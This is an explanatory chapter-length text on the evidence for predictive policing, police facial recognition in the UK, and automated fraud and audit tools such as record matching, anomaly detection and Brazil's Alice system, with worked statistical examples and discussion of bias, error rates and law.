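### Forecasting places in Oakland, Los Angeles and Plainfield

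The commercial algorithm was PredPol, whose maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. It uses an idea from earthquake science, that one event makes others nearby more likely for a while. It divides a city into boxes and estimates the crime rate in each as a constant background rate plus contributions from every past crime there, with each contribution fading over time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the good objection that police aren't everywhere, unlike seismographs, which detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

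In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly poor and non-white areas than elsewhere. They then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

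That disparity comes from the original records and would exist without feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places then widened over the year. This shows that the loop can occur under that assumption, but Oakland's police did not follow these forecasts. The study also counts drug crime where users live, which may not be where they buy or carry drugs.

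Bias does not grow steadily in every simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares three systems in simulations of Baltimore and finds that bias grew in most scenarios. In some, a change in the pattern of crime data shifted police attention from one racial group towards another. The models also responded differently to feedback.

The best evidence in favour of forecasting comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Each day, the PredPol algorithm and a crime analyst separately mapped boxes of 150 by 150 metres, normally 20 per shift, as likely sites of burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. A random draw decided which map officers received that day, and the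 officers didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered a total of 510 days across the three divisions.

The algorithm was better at predicting reported crime. Its boxes contained 4.2% of the crimes on the days when officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes. Both shares are small, but the boxes covered very little ground. The algorithm also repeated locations more often. In one division, 62% of its boxes were in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. This repetition would sustain a feedback loop if patrols added to the crime record.

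The trial's evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. The headline 7.4% reduction comes from a regression of daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On the algorithm's days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. The 7.4% is the estimated difference in crime between average patrol time and none, so it doesn't measure the difference between the algorithm and the analysts. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, wrongly describes it as the reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol compared with the analysts' patrols.

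The trial randomised the maps but not the patrol minutes. Officers visited boxes when they had time, and calls for service took up that time, so a day with more crime could easily have fewer patrol minutes even if patrols prevented nothing. The slope was steeper on the algorithm's days than on the analysts', but the difference is smaller than its standard error. Dividing the paper's crime counts by the number of days gives about 7.8 crimes per division on the algorithm's days and 7.7 on the analysts'. These counts show no advantage for the algorithm, though they leave out some shifts in one division. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board.

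If patrols deter burglars, the loop could run in reverse, because crime would fall in patrolled areas and the forecast would then send police elsewhere. Whether patrols raise or lower the number of recorded crimes depends on whether they mostly discover crimes or mostly prevent them. A separate trial by the RAND Corporation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026).

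The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. The city had bought the software, but police said they had never used its predictions to direct patrols. This made the comparison an unusually clean test of accuracy, because deterrence can't explain the misses. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives a success rate of 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

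Much of this failure is due to the low base rate of the crimes being predicted. Geolitica made about 80 predictions a day for types of crime that residents and police reported only 336 times in almost ten months. Even if every one had matched a prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%, or slightly more where predictions overlapped. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative. It was 34 of the 336, or 10%. The Markup judges this slightly better than choosing locations at random, but gives no figure for random choice. It also asked the other 37 police departments in its earlier investigation for arrests that came directly from a prediction, and none could name one.

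Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023 and announced no successor. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

### Forecasting people in Chicago

Chicago's police forecast which people would be involved in violence. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which drew on arrest data and location.

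Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND evaluated the 2013 pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have used the list to find suspects, in which case later data would make the forecast look more accurate than it was. The police stopped using the list in 2019.

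### What police use in 2025 and 2026

Police forecasting has continued after the products that made it famous disappeared. Avon and Somerset Police in England built at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, missed court dates and domestic abuse, according to Blogspan's *Predictive Policing*, a German account of a 2026 investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates. The audit firm Eticas found that one burglary model stayed below 10% accuracy for three years, and that an app for managing offenders identified only one in three actual offenders. When the force tried to cover five local authorities, it could not agree on data sharing and lost Bristol's social data, after which its models relied mainly on police records. The auditors could not find the source code or the list of variables, so they could not do a proper evaluation.

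*Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, describes a pilot that the University of South Florida and the Sarasota police began in February 2026 to forecast crime and help plan patrols. It also covers PoliceAI, a British national centre with £75 million in funding over three years, but the early successes the report cites involve searching video and translating documents. Police interest seems to be shifting from forecasts towards tools for investigation.

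The US Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed these findings from the news site 404 Media in September 2026. The stops produce labels only for drivers the units picked, so a record of successful searches would not show whether the units pick drivers better than chance would.

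Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It also bans selling such systems or putting them into service for that purpose. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

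The ban covers only systems that rely "solely" on profiling, so a force could add other evidence to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. The system would then normally count as high-risk under the Act and have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so it doesn't address the feedback loop in Eastside and Westside. According to the Act's recitals, it also doesn't cover tools that use suspicious transactions to estimate the likelihood of fraud by companies.

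### Random searches and what they cost

The most direct way to learn what a system is missing is to examine some cases at random. In the urn model, an officer who visits districts at random eventually learns their true crime rates. If the police in the two-district example visited each district once at random and kept a separate tally of those visits, that tally would show 5 to 5, while the main record would show 110 to 40. Keeping the tally separate matters because a few random visits would have little effect on a record made up mostly of targeted ones.

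A random sample can include some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as every case has a known chance of selection above zero. An agency might check one in 20 high-scoring claims and one in 500 low-scoring ones, and count each low-scoring claim it checks as 500 when it estimates the total. This directs more effort to likely breaches, but the estimate can be unstable because a few rare breaches among the low-scoring claims can change it a lot.

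In the earlier example of a million claims, 2% are wrongful and 22% of flags are correct. If the agency moves 1,000 checks from flagged claims to random ones, it will find about 20 wrongful claims instead of 222 and investigate about 200 more innocent people. Only about 6 of the 20 will be claims that the model had missed. The estimate of the 2% base rate will have a margin of error of almost one percentage point either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many checks. Comparing small groups or individual neighbourhoods takes even more.

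Tax agencies can use random checks more easily than police can. Only about 2% of the IRS's audits were random research audits, and these were thorough. An officer on a random patrol learns only what is visible from the street. Random patrols also do little to prevent crime, as Mohler and colleagues note from earlier research, because most places have little crime at any given time. Police would learn more by stopping people at random, but this would subject many innocent people to searches, and US police generally need reasonable suspicion to stop someone.

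Police can get part of the benefit from data they don't collect themselves, such as the health survey in the Oakland study or surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes another substitute, which uses disagreement between officials. If one official searches a kind of case that another would leave alone, the results help fill in the missing labels. This method provides no information about the cases that every official leaves alone.

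## Matching faces against police watchlists

Facial recognition software estimates whether two images show the same person, rather than forecasting crime. An officer who stops someone the software has matched can often find out within minutes whether the match was right. Police therefore know more about their false matches than about their failed crime forecasts, but they know little about the wanted people their cameras miss.

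### From a face to an alert

A *watchlist* is the set of face images that a police system compares with the faces it detects. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, software finds a face in a picture, converts its features into a template (a list of numbers, or vector), and compares that template with those of known people. Each comparison produces a similarity score.

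One common score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u. Suppose a passer-by's template is (2, 1, 2) and two watchlist templates are (2, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 2), though real templates have many more entries. All three vectors have length 3. The first comparison gives (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89 and the second gives (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44.

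The system raises an alert when a score reaches a threshold. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), its log of live deployments from January to mid-October. At that setting, only the first comparison in the example would raise an alert. A score of 0.64 is a point on one product's scale, not a 64% chance that the two people are the same. As with a risk score, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people.

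A larger watchlist also makes false alerts more likely, because the system compares each passer-by with every image on it. Most of the Met's lists held between 17,000 and 19,000 images. Doubling the list would roughly double an innocent person's small chance of a false alert.

After an alert, officers near the camera compare the images and decide whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the passer-by's image.

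### Live, retrospective and handheld searches

Police in the UK use the same basic technique in three ways:

| | Live | Retrospective | Officer-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Everyone who passes a camera | A suspect on CCTV, a phone or social media | One person whom an officer photographs |
| Compared with | A watchlist for that deployment | Millions of custody photographs | Custody photographs |
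| Result | Usually nothing, sometimes an alert | A list of the most similar faces | The best match above a threshold |
| First check | Officers on the street | A trained operator, then an investigator | The officer with the device |

Retrospective searches are the older and more widespread use. Police forces run about 25,000 a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million searchable custody images, according to *Summary* (2025), the government's account of a test of the database's algorithm. The Met only began piloting handheld searches, with 100 officers, on 17 November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*.

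A live system raises no alert for almost everyone it scans. A retrospective search returns a list of people, at most one of whom can be the suspect, so its accuracy depends far more on whoever reads the list. After a mistaken live alert, an officer can talk to the person and check their identity on the spot, whereas someone wrongly picked from a list may first hear of it when police come to arrest them.

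### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Met's figures for live use look good by either of two measures, but the measures are easy to confuse. The first column below uses POST's figures from the force's latest annual report, and the second comes from adding up the roughly 295 entries in the 2026 log:

| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces seen | Over 3 million | About 4.6 million |
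| Alerts | 2,077 | About 2,880 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| False alerts per face | About 1 in 330,000 | About 1 in 270,000 |
| False alerts per alert | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 170 |
| Arrests | 962 | About 1,500 |

The rate of false alerts per face is tiny partly because almost no one who walks past is on the list. A shopper can use it to judge how likely the system is to flag them by mistake. An officer responding to an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus the precision.

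If the software wrongly flagged one face in 1,000, scanning 4.6 million faces would produce about 4,600 false alerts and some 2,860 true ones. More than 60% of alerts would be wrong, even though the software's maker could still advertise 99.9% accuracy. The Met avoids this only because its rate of false alerts per face is hundreds of times lower.

A low false-match rate per face does not make a deployment useful, either. British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces at London railway stations in a six-month trial and reportedly had one false match, a lower rate than the Met's. The trial led to no arrests and cost over £320,000, according to Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, in *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*

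The Met's log also includes about 50 alerts that the force counts as true but lists as unconfirmed. If all of these were false, the error rate would rise to about one in 44 alerts, which is still low but roughly four times the headline figure. Neither rate includes people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, because a missed person leaves no entry in the log. Testers can measure misses by putting volunteers' photographs on a list and sending the volunteers past the cameras.

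A true alert means only that the software identified the right person. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that police did not want to arrest most of the people flagged in 2024–25. In the 2026 log, more than a third of alerts led to no action. Watchlists can include people who must obey court orders, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the system to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other stops may have been worthwhile, but a correct match doesn't show that they were.

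### What arrest counts cannot show

Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That is about one arrest for every 15,600 faces, compared with one for every 3,100 in the Met's 2026 log. The watchlists or the streets chosen could explain the difference as easily as the software.

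An arrest during a facial recognition deployment may be unrelated to the technology. Suffolk Constabulary reported four arrests across three operations in August 2026, but two were made during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts.

The most prominent evidence in the police's favour comes from Croydon, in south London. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at two ends of the high street and switched them on when officers were present. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, more than 470,000 faces, 173 arrests and one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier.

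The Met gives no figure for a comparable town centre without the cameras, so crime might have fallen anyway. The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls without any intervention in places picked when it is high. The Met had already used facial recognition there, so the earlier period doesn't show crime levels without the technology. The extra officers on the street could also have deterred offenders. Choosing deployment days at random, as the Los Angeles trial did with its patrol maps, would help separate these explanations.

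The 173 arrests have a similar problem. Without the cameras, some of the people would probably have stayed free, such as a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, but police might have found others by visiting their addresses. Judging the cameras requires knowing how many additional people they helped to catch, and whether the same officers could have caught more by other means.

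An arrest does not establish guilt either. The Metropolitan Police said in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that more than 1,000 of over 1,400 people arrested through live deployments had been charged or cautioned. But the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

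There is even less evidence for retrospective searches, despite more than 300,000 requests a year. The police inspectorate found that forces generally "couldn’t clearly show performance improvements" from them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

### Errors by race, sex and age

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has tested both live and retrospective systems. POST reports that the NPL's 2023 analysis found a substantial improvement in accuracy and no difference in performance between population groups. Conditions outside a test can be worse, with crowds, poor images and partly covered faces.

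NPL's later test of Cognitec, the algorithm used to search the national database, had more troubling results. If the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned them in more than 99% of searches at the setting police used. But the government's *Summary* says that in "a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from "some demographic groups" in its results. The *Summary* doesn't name the groups, but POST reports that the test found more false positives for Black and Asian faces. The highest rate, 9.9%, was for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. NPL designed the test to examine age as well, but the *Summary* gives no results by age.

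A system can also correctly recognise some groups more often than others. In March 2026, a Cambridge study found that facial recognition correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than other ethnic groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. When police use a watchlist, a wanted Black person is therefore more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. Essex Police suspended live use that month over accuracy and bias concerns, then revised its procedures and said it was confident that deployments could resume.

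Live deployments produce too few errors to show whether error rates differ by race. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18. If a quarter were, it would happen about one time in 2,400. That share depends on both who passes the cameras and who is on the watchlist, since a false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the list.

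The Home Office has bought a replacement for Cognitec and calls it "without bias". The *Summary* says only that police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation. The test result applies only if forces keep to those settings.

### Shaun Thompson and Alvi Choudhury

In February 2024, the Met's live facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner, to a watchlist image of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The Met says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false live alert. This is consistent with Thompson's account, but it doesn't cover people who, like him, were stopped and questioned without being arrested.

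In January 2026, a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Police handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, but acknowledged in writing that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police and the Hampshire force, whose officers arrested him.

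The visual check was a weak safeguard even without automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The software had searched for faces that resembled the suspect's, so any innocent person it returned was likely to look like him. An officer who notices the resemblance learns little that the score didn't already show. Evidence from another source, such as where Choudhury was at the time of the burglary, would have been a much better test.

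National rules already require police to treat a retrospective match as intelligence and look for corroboration before acting on it. In November 2026, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand this requirement. In a separate Home Office survey of 779 database users, roughly a third either wrongly thought that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence or were unsure whether it does.

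### The police case and the civil liberties case

Supporters argue that live facial recognition finds dangerous people quickly, rarely stops the wrong person and leaves the decision to an officer. The Met's error figures support the second claim well. Sampson adds that ordinary CCTV keeps images of everybody, while a live system deletes faces that don't match. He suggests that live use may therefore be less intrusive.

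Big Brother Watch objects to the scan itself. Its legal officer, Jasleen Chaggar, argues in *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* that the technology treats every passer-by as "a suspect by default". Better software can't answer this objection, because even a perfect system would have checked more than four million people in London to find fewer than 3,000. Sampson's comparison with CCTV doesn't fully answer it either. Deleting a face limits later misuse, but the person has still had their identity checked, which a plain camera doesn't do. His argument is stronger as a reason to regulate searches of stored footage more tightly.

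Opinion polls offer some support to each side. Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. In polling by the civil liberties group Liberty, 48% opposed its use on high streets, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. These results are compatible, because people can want police to search for a rapist's face and still not want a camera van outside the supermarket.

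### What the UK courts decided

The UK has no statute specifically on police facial recognition, so judges have had to decide whether general law and a force's own policy constrain officers enough. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court found that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras.

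Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a similar challenge to the Met's revised policy and lost in the High Court on 21 April 2026. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the judges again considered whether officers had too much discretion, but found that this policy set clear enough limits on who, why and where. It also required officers to consider proportionality before each deployment. The court accepted that a power can be broad if its conditions are clear, and it did not consider live facial recognition as intrusive as DNA sampling or bugging.

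The judgment was narrower than the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, suggested when he said it "confirms that the Met is right", as quoted in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The court did not rule on whether the deployments were disproportionate, because Thompson and Carlo had not argued that they were. Nor did it rule on discrimination, because they had raised concerns about it but brought no claim on that ground. The court judged the policy's current terms and declined to speculate about future uses of the technology.

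### Audits and the plan for a statute

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised audits of five police forces in *Facial recognition in policing* in August 2026. The forces wholly or partly accepted the 107 recommendations. Compliance was generally better for live use than for retrospective searches. The urgent problems included unclear senior responsibility, poor records, images from inappropriate sources and inadequate checks for accuracy and bias.

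A later audit of the Met found the same pattern. It made 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective use, and all three that the ICO marked as urgent were about retrospective use, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The evidence from the audits, the inspectorate and Choudhury's arrest suggests that searches of recorded images need attention sooner than live cameras, which attract most of the protests.

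On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for a statute and an independent watchdog. The law would require independent bias tests and a statutory code of practice for police, and businesses would have a separate code. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force, so it could not ban a system on its own.

The central limit on live facial recognition may turn out to be weak. Police could use it only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", but with 18,000 people on a watchlist, officers could say that about almost any busy street in London. The Met already has a category for deployments based on specific intelligence about where a wanted person is, but no deployment in its 2026 log is listed under it. About 95% are listed as "crime hotspot" deployments, and the rest are for events. A coalition of 12 civil liberties groups wants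 police to have to show that the person they seek will be at the location, and to obtain independent authorisation each time.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked what would go into the statute and what into the code, how the law would measure proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. As of his statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. The government also intends to use live facial recognition beyond crime, for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

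Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours and stop if refused, a rule that Liberty wants the UK to copy. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, so a general search for thousands of people in a crime hotspot would be very hard to justify. The Act regulates retrospective searches, like the one that led to Choudhury's arrest, as high-risk rather than banning them.

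## Searching whole sets of accounts and contracts

Auditors traditionally examined only a small part of an organisation's records, but many now use software to test every payment, contract or ledger entry, a method called *full-population testing*. Testing one more digital record costs almost nothing, but following up an alert still takes an auditor's time, so the system's usefulness depends on how often its alerts are worth pursuing.

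### From a sample to every transaction

An auditor who samples a ledger picks entries at random, checks each against evidence such as an invoice or delivery note, and draws a conclusion about the rest. Suppose the ledger contains 200,000 payments and the auditor finds no errors in a random sample of 60. If 5% of all payments were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the auditor can be roughly 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

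That says little about rare fraud. If 40 of the 200,000 payments are fraudulent, the chance that the sample contains even one of them is

1 − 0.9998⁶⁰ = 1.2%

Testing every payment removes the risk that a sample leaves out the 40 by chance, but software can still miss them if its test doesn't cover what is wrong with them. A check that each payment has an approved invoice will pass a payment for goods that never arrived if somebody approved the invoice. An auditor with a sample of 60 might go to the warehouse and look for the goods. Auditors therefore still need to examine some of the payments that the software passed, for the same reason that tax agencies need random audits.

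### Matching records across databases

Record matching needs legal access to both sets of records and some way of telling whether two records describe the same person. Suppose an agency compares the people it pays with a register of deaths:

| Person paid | Person in the death register | Same ID number? | Same name and birth date? | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Costa, 4 March 1951, no. 7312 | Ana Costa, 4 March 1951, no. 7312 | Yes | Yes | One person |
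| João Lima, 9 May 1948, no. 5540 | João Lima, 9 May 1948, no. 5504 | No | Yes | One person, with two digits swapped |
| Maria Silva, 2 June 1950, no. 8127 | Maria Silva, 2 June 1950, no. 3966 | No | Yes | Two people |

If the agency matches on ID numbers, it keeps paying João Lima after his death. Matching on names and birth dates catches that error, but the agency may then stop Maria Silva's pension because a stranger with the same name and birth date died. Such coincidences are common in long lists. With 10,000 living and 1,000 dead Maria Silvas, there are 10 million pairs to compare. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 30 years, about 900 of these pairs will share a birth date by chance.

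Even a correct match can have an innocent explanation. In *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026), GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Congress that GAO had matched recipients of a health insurance tax credit against death records and found more than 58,000 who had died, about 0.4% of recipients in 2023. In 7,000 of these cases, the reported date of death came before enrollment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the date is wrong. In the others, investigators would have to check whether payments continued after the death. GAO calls the results preliminary and treats them as signs of potential fraud. Record matching went wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false welfare debts by comparing annual income records with fortnightly benefit payments.

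Legal access to data can be harder for agencies to obtain than software. The US Treasury runs Do Not Pay, a service that lets agencies check payees against lists of dead people, ineligible organisations and invalid bank accounts. Agencies must use it to review payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*. But in the 2024 fiscal year only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps for access to all its databases, the Treasury official Renata Miskell told Congress (*Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026). She also said a related system, which looks for people claiming benefits in more than one state, had identified about $1.3 billion in improper payments in 2025, by the Treasury's own figures.

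Italy's VeRa system compares tax returns with bank account movements, income and electronic payments. According to the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, the Italian tax administration used it in 2022 to identify about a million high-risk cases and prevented nearly €7 billion in fraud. These second-hand figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because a case flagged as high-risk may not involve fraud. Money can pass through an account without being taxable income, for example when a parent lends a child the deposit for a flat.

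### Finding entries unlike the rest

*Anomaly detection* looks for entries that differ from the others. It needs a group of comparable entries, but no list of known frauds. For example, the Brazilian newspaper Jornal Panorama Minas reports that Alice, software that checks Brazilian public purchases, flagged 500 ml bottles of water priced at R$147.65 each.

Suppose the other five purchases in the comparison cost R$1.20, R$1.30, R$1.40, R$1.50 and R$1.60. A common rule flags any price more than three standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation measures how spread out the values are). The rule misses the R$147.65 bottle because its absurd price raises the average to R$25.78 and the standard deviation to about R$60, which puts the bottle only two standard deviations above the average.

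A sturdier method uses the median, the middle value when the prices are in order:

score = distance from the median / median of all such distances

The median price is R$1.45 and the median distance from it is R$0.15. The expensive bottle therefore scores 146.20 / 0.15, or about 975, and no other bottle scores above 2. A threshold of 5 would isolate it.

An anomaly score doesn't explain an unusual price, which could reflect fraud, a misplaced decimal point or a pallet of water that a clerk entered as one bottle. Many unusual entries are lawful. A company may buy a building once in 20 years, and its finance director may post large corrections on the last day of the year. But an employee who pays a fake supplier €900 every month can produce entries that look normal. If enough suppliers overcharge for water, the inflated price becomes the median, so an honest supplier's price looks anomalous.

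### More alerts than anyone can read

If the software flags 30 of the 40 fraudulent payments in the ledger of 200,000 and 1% of the sound ones, it will produce about 2,030 alerts, of which 1.5% are correct. Checking them at half an hour each would take one auditor more than half a working year. Thomas warns that if there are too many incorrect alerts, agencies could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than they save by using it.

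The easiest remedy is to raise the threshold, but this doesn't make the software any better at telling fraudulent payments from sound ones. Suppose it now flags 10 of the fraudulent payments and 400 sound ones. Alerts have fallen by 80% and precision has risen to 2.4%, which a manager could present as an improvement, but the software now misses 30 frauds instead of 10. A better test would find more fraud for the same number of alerts. An audit office can use random audits or planted false entries to check whether a test does this.

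A second program can shorten the queue of flagged cases. In November 2020, the US Small Business Administration and its contractor introduced a machine-learning tool that scored applications for loan forgiveness. According to Thomas, the tool also cleared batches of loans that automated screening had flagged, if they seemed low-risk. This may be a sensible use of staff time, but the cleared loans need random checks too.

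### Reading documents against a written test

Matching and anomaly detection work on data in columns, but much of the information auditors need is in contracts and invoices. Auditors can give a language model these documents and a test in plain words, such as "flag every invoice for work done after the contract ended".

Suppose a contract ended on 30 June. One invoice, dated 12 July, is for work done in June, and another, dated 28 July, is for work done in July. Only the second should raise an alert, and only if the parties did not sign an extension. The model may flag the first because it confuses the invoice date with the date of the work. If the parties signed an extension but nobody gave it to the model, the model will wrongly flag the second. It may also produce a date that appears nowhere in the documents. Invented facts like this have turned up in police files too.

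Giving the model less of the job is safer. The model can copy out each relevant date and the sentence containing it, and ordinary code can then compare the dates. An auditor who doubts an alert can check one sentence instead of the entire contract. This approach doesn't help when a document is missing, or when the test is so vague that two auditors would apply it differently.

### Alice in Brazil

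Alice combines several of these methods. It collects tender notices from government purchasing sites and the official gazette, analyses their text, checks the details against 46 databases and sends alerts to auditors, according to Borges, Belga and colleagues. They describe its use at the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which oversees spending from inside the federal government. Alice processes about 500 tender notices a day and 13,000 purchases a month, far more than the CGU's roughly 1,157 auditors could read.

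Dantas and Martins studied the CGU's use of Alice and found that 76.4% of its alerts were unfounded. They still concluded that its financial benefits exceeded its costs, including the hours auditors spent on bad alerts. This is possible because one correct alert may stop a contract worth millions. At that error rate, an alert justifies a phone call to the purchasing office, but it would be a poor reason to suspend a tender automatically.

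*Matriz de Evidências*, a worksheet by auditors at Brazil's defence ministry, shows how an alert can be wrong even when the software finds the words it searches for. Alice flagged a clause in a 2025 tender that required a professional registration. The auditors read on and saw that the winner had to show the registration only after signing the contract. No bidder had lost the tender because of the clause, and the auditors judged the alert unfounded.

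Brazil's national audit office, the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), also uses Alice. Between April 2022 and February 2023, it used Alice to help examine 95 information technology tenders worth more than R$6 billion. Its auditors sent 42 messages to purchasing managers and held 21 meetings. The managers then revoked or suspended 26 of the tenders, or 27%. In the 2023–24 round, the TCU examined 196 such tenders, and managers revoked or suspended 61 of them, or 31%.

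Those results are concrete, since a revoked tender can't waste money, but it's unclear how much Alice contributed to them. The TCU's staff chose and argued the cases, and in the later round they also drew on news reports and what they had learned in earlier years. Managers also revoke some tenders for their own reasons, so a fair comparison would need similar tenders whose managers the TCU hadn't contacted.

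Estimates of the money saved have the same problem. Menezes (2022) estimated that the TCU averted about R$291 million in spending with its AI tool between 2017 and 2020, but found that few officials were held to account for fraud or corruption as a result. That doesn't necessarily mean the tool failed, because stopping a tender early leaves less wrongdoing to punish. In its management report for 2025, the CGU says Alice contributed to 70 financial benefits worth a total of R$2.98 billion. The average is about R$43 million per benefit, so a handful of large contracts could account for much of the total.

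### The US Treasury's check-fraud figures

The US Treasury makes about 1.4 billion payments a year, worth nearly $7 trillion. In late 2022 it began using machine learning to spot fraudulent checks quickly enough to recover the money from the banks involved. CNN's Matt Egan reports in *AI helped the feds catch $1 billion of fraud in one year* that the Treasury did not use generative AI for this. Officials told him that agencies make the final decision on whether something is fraud.

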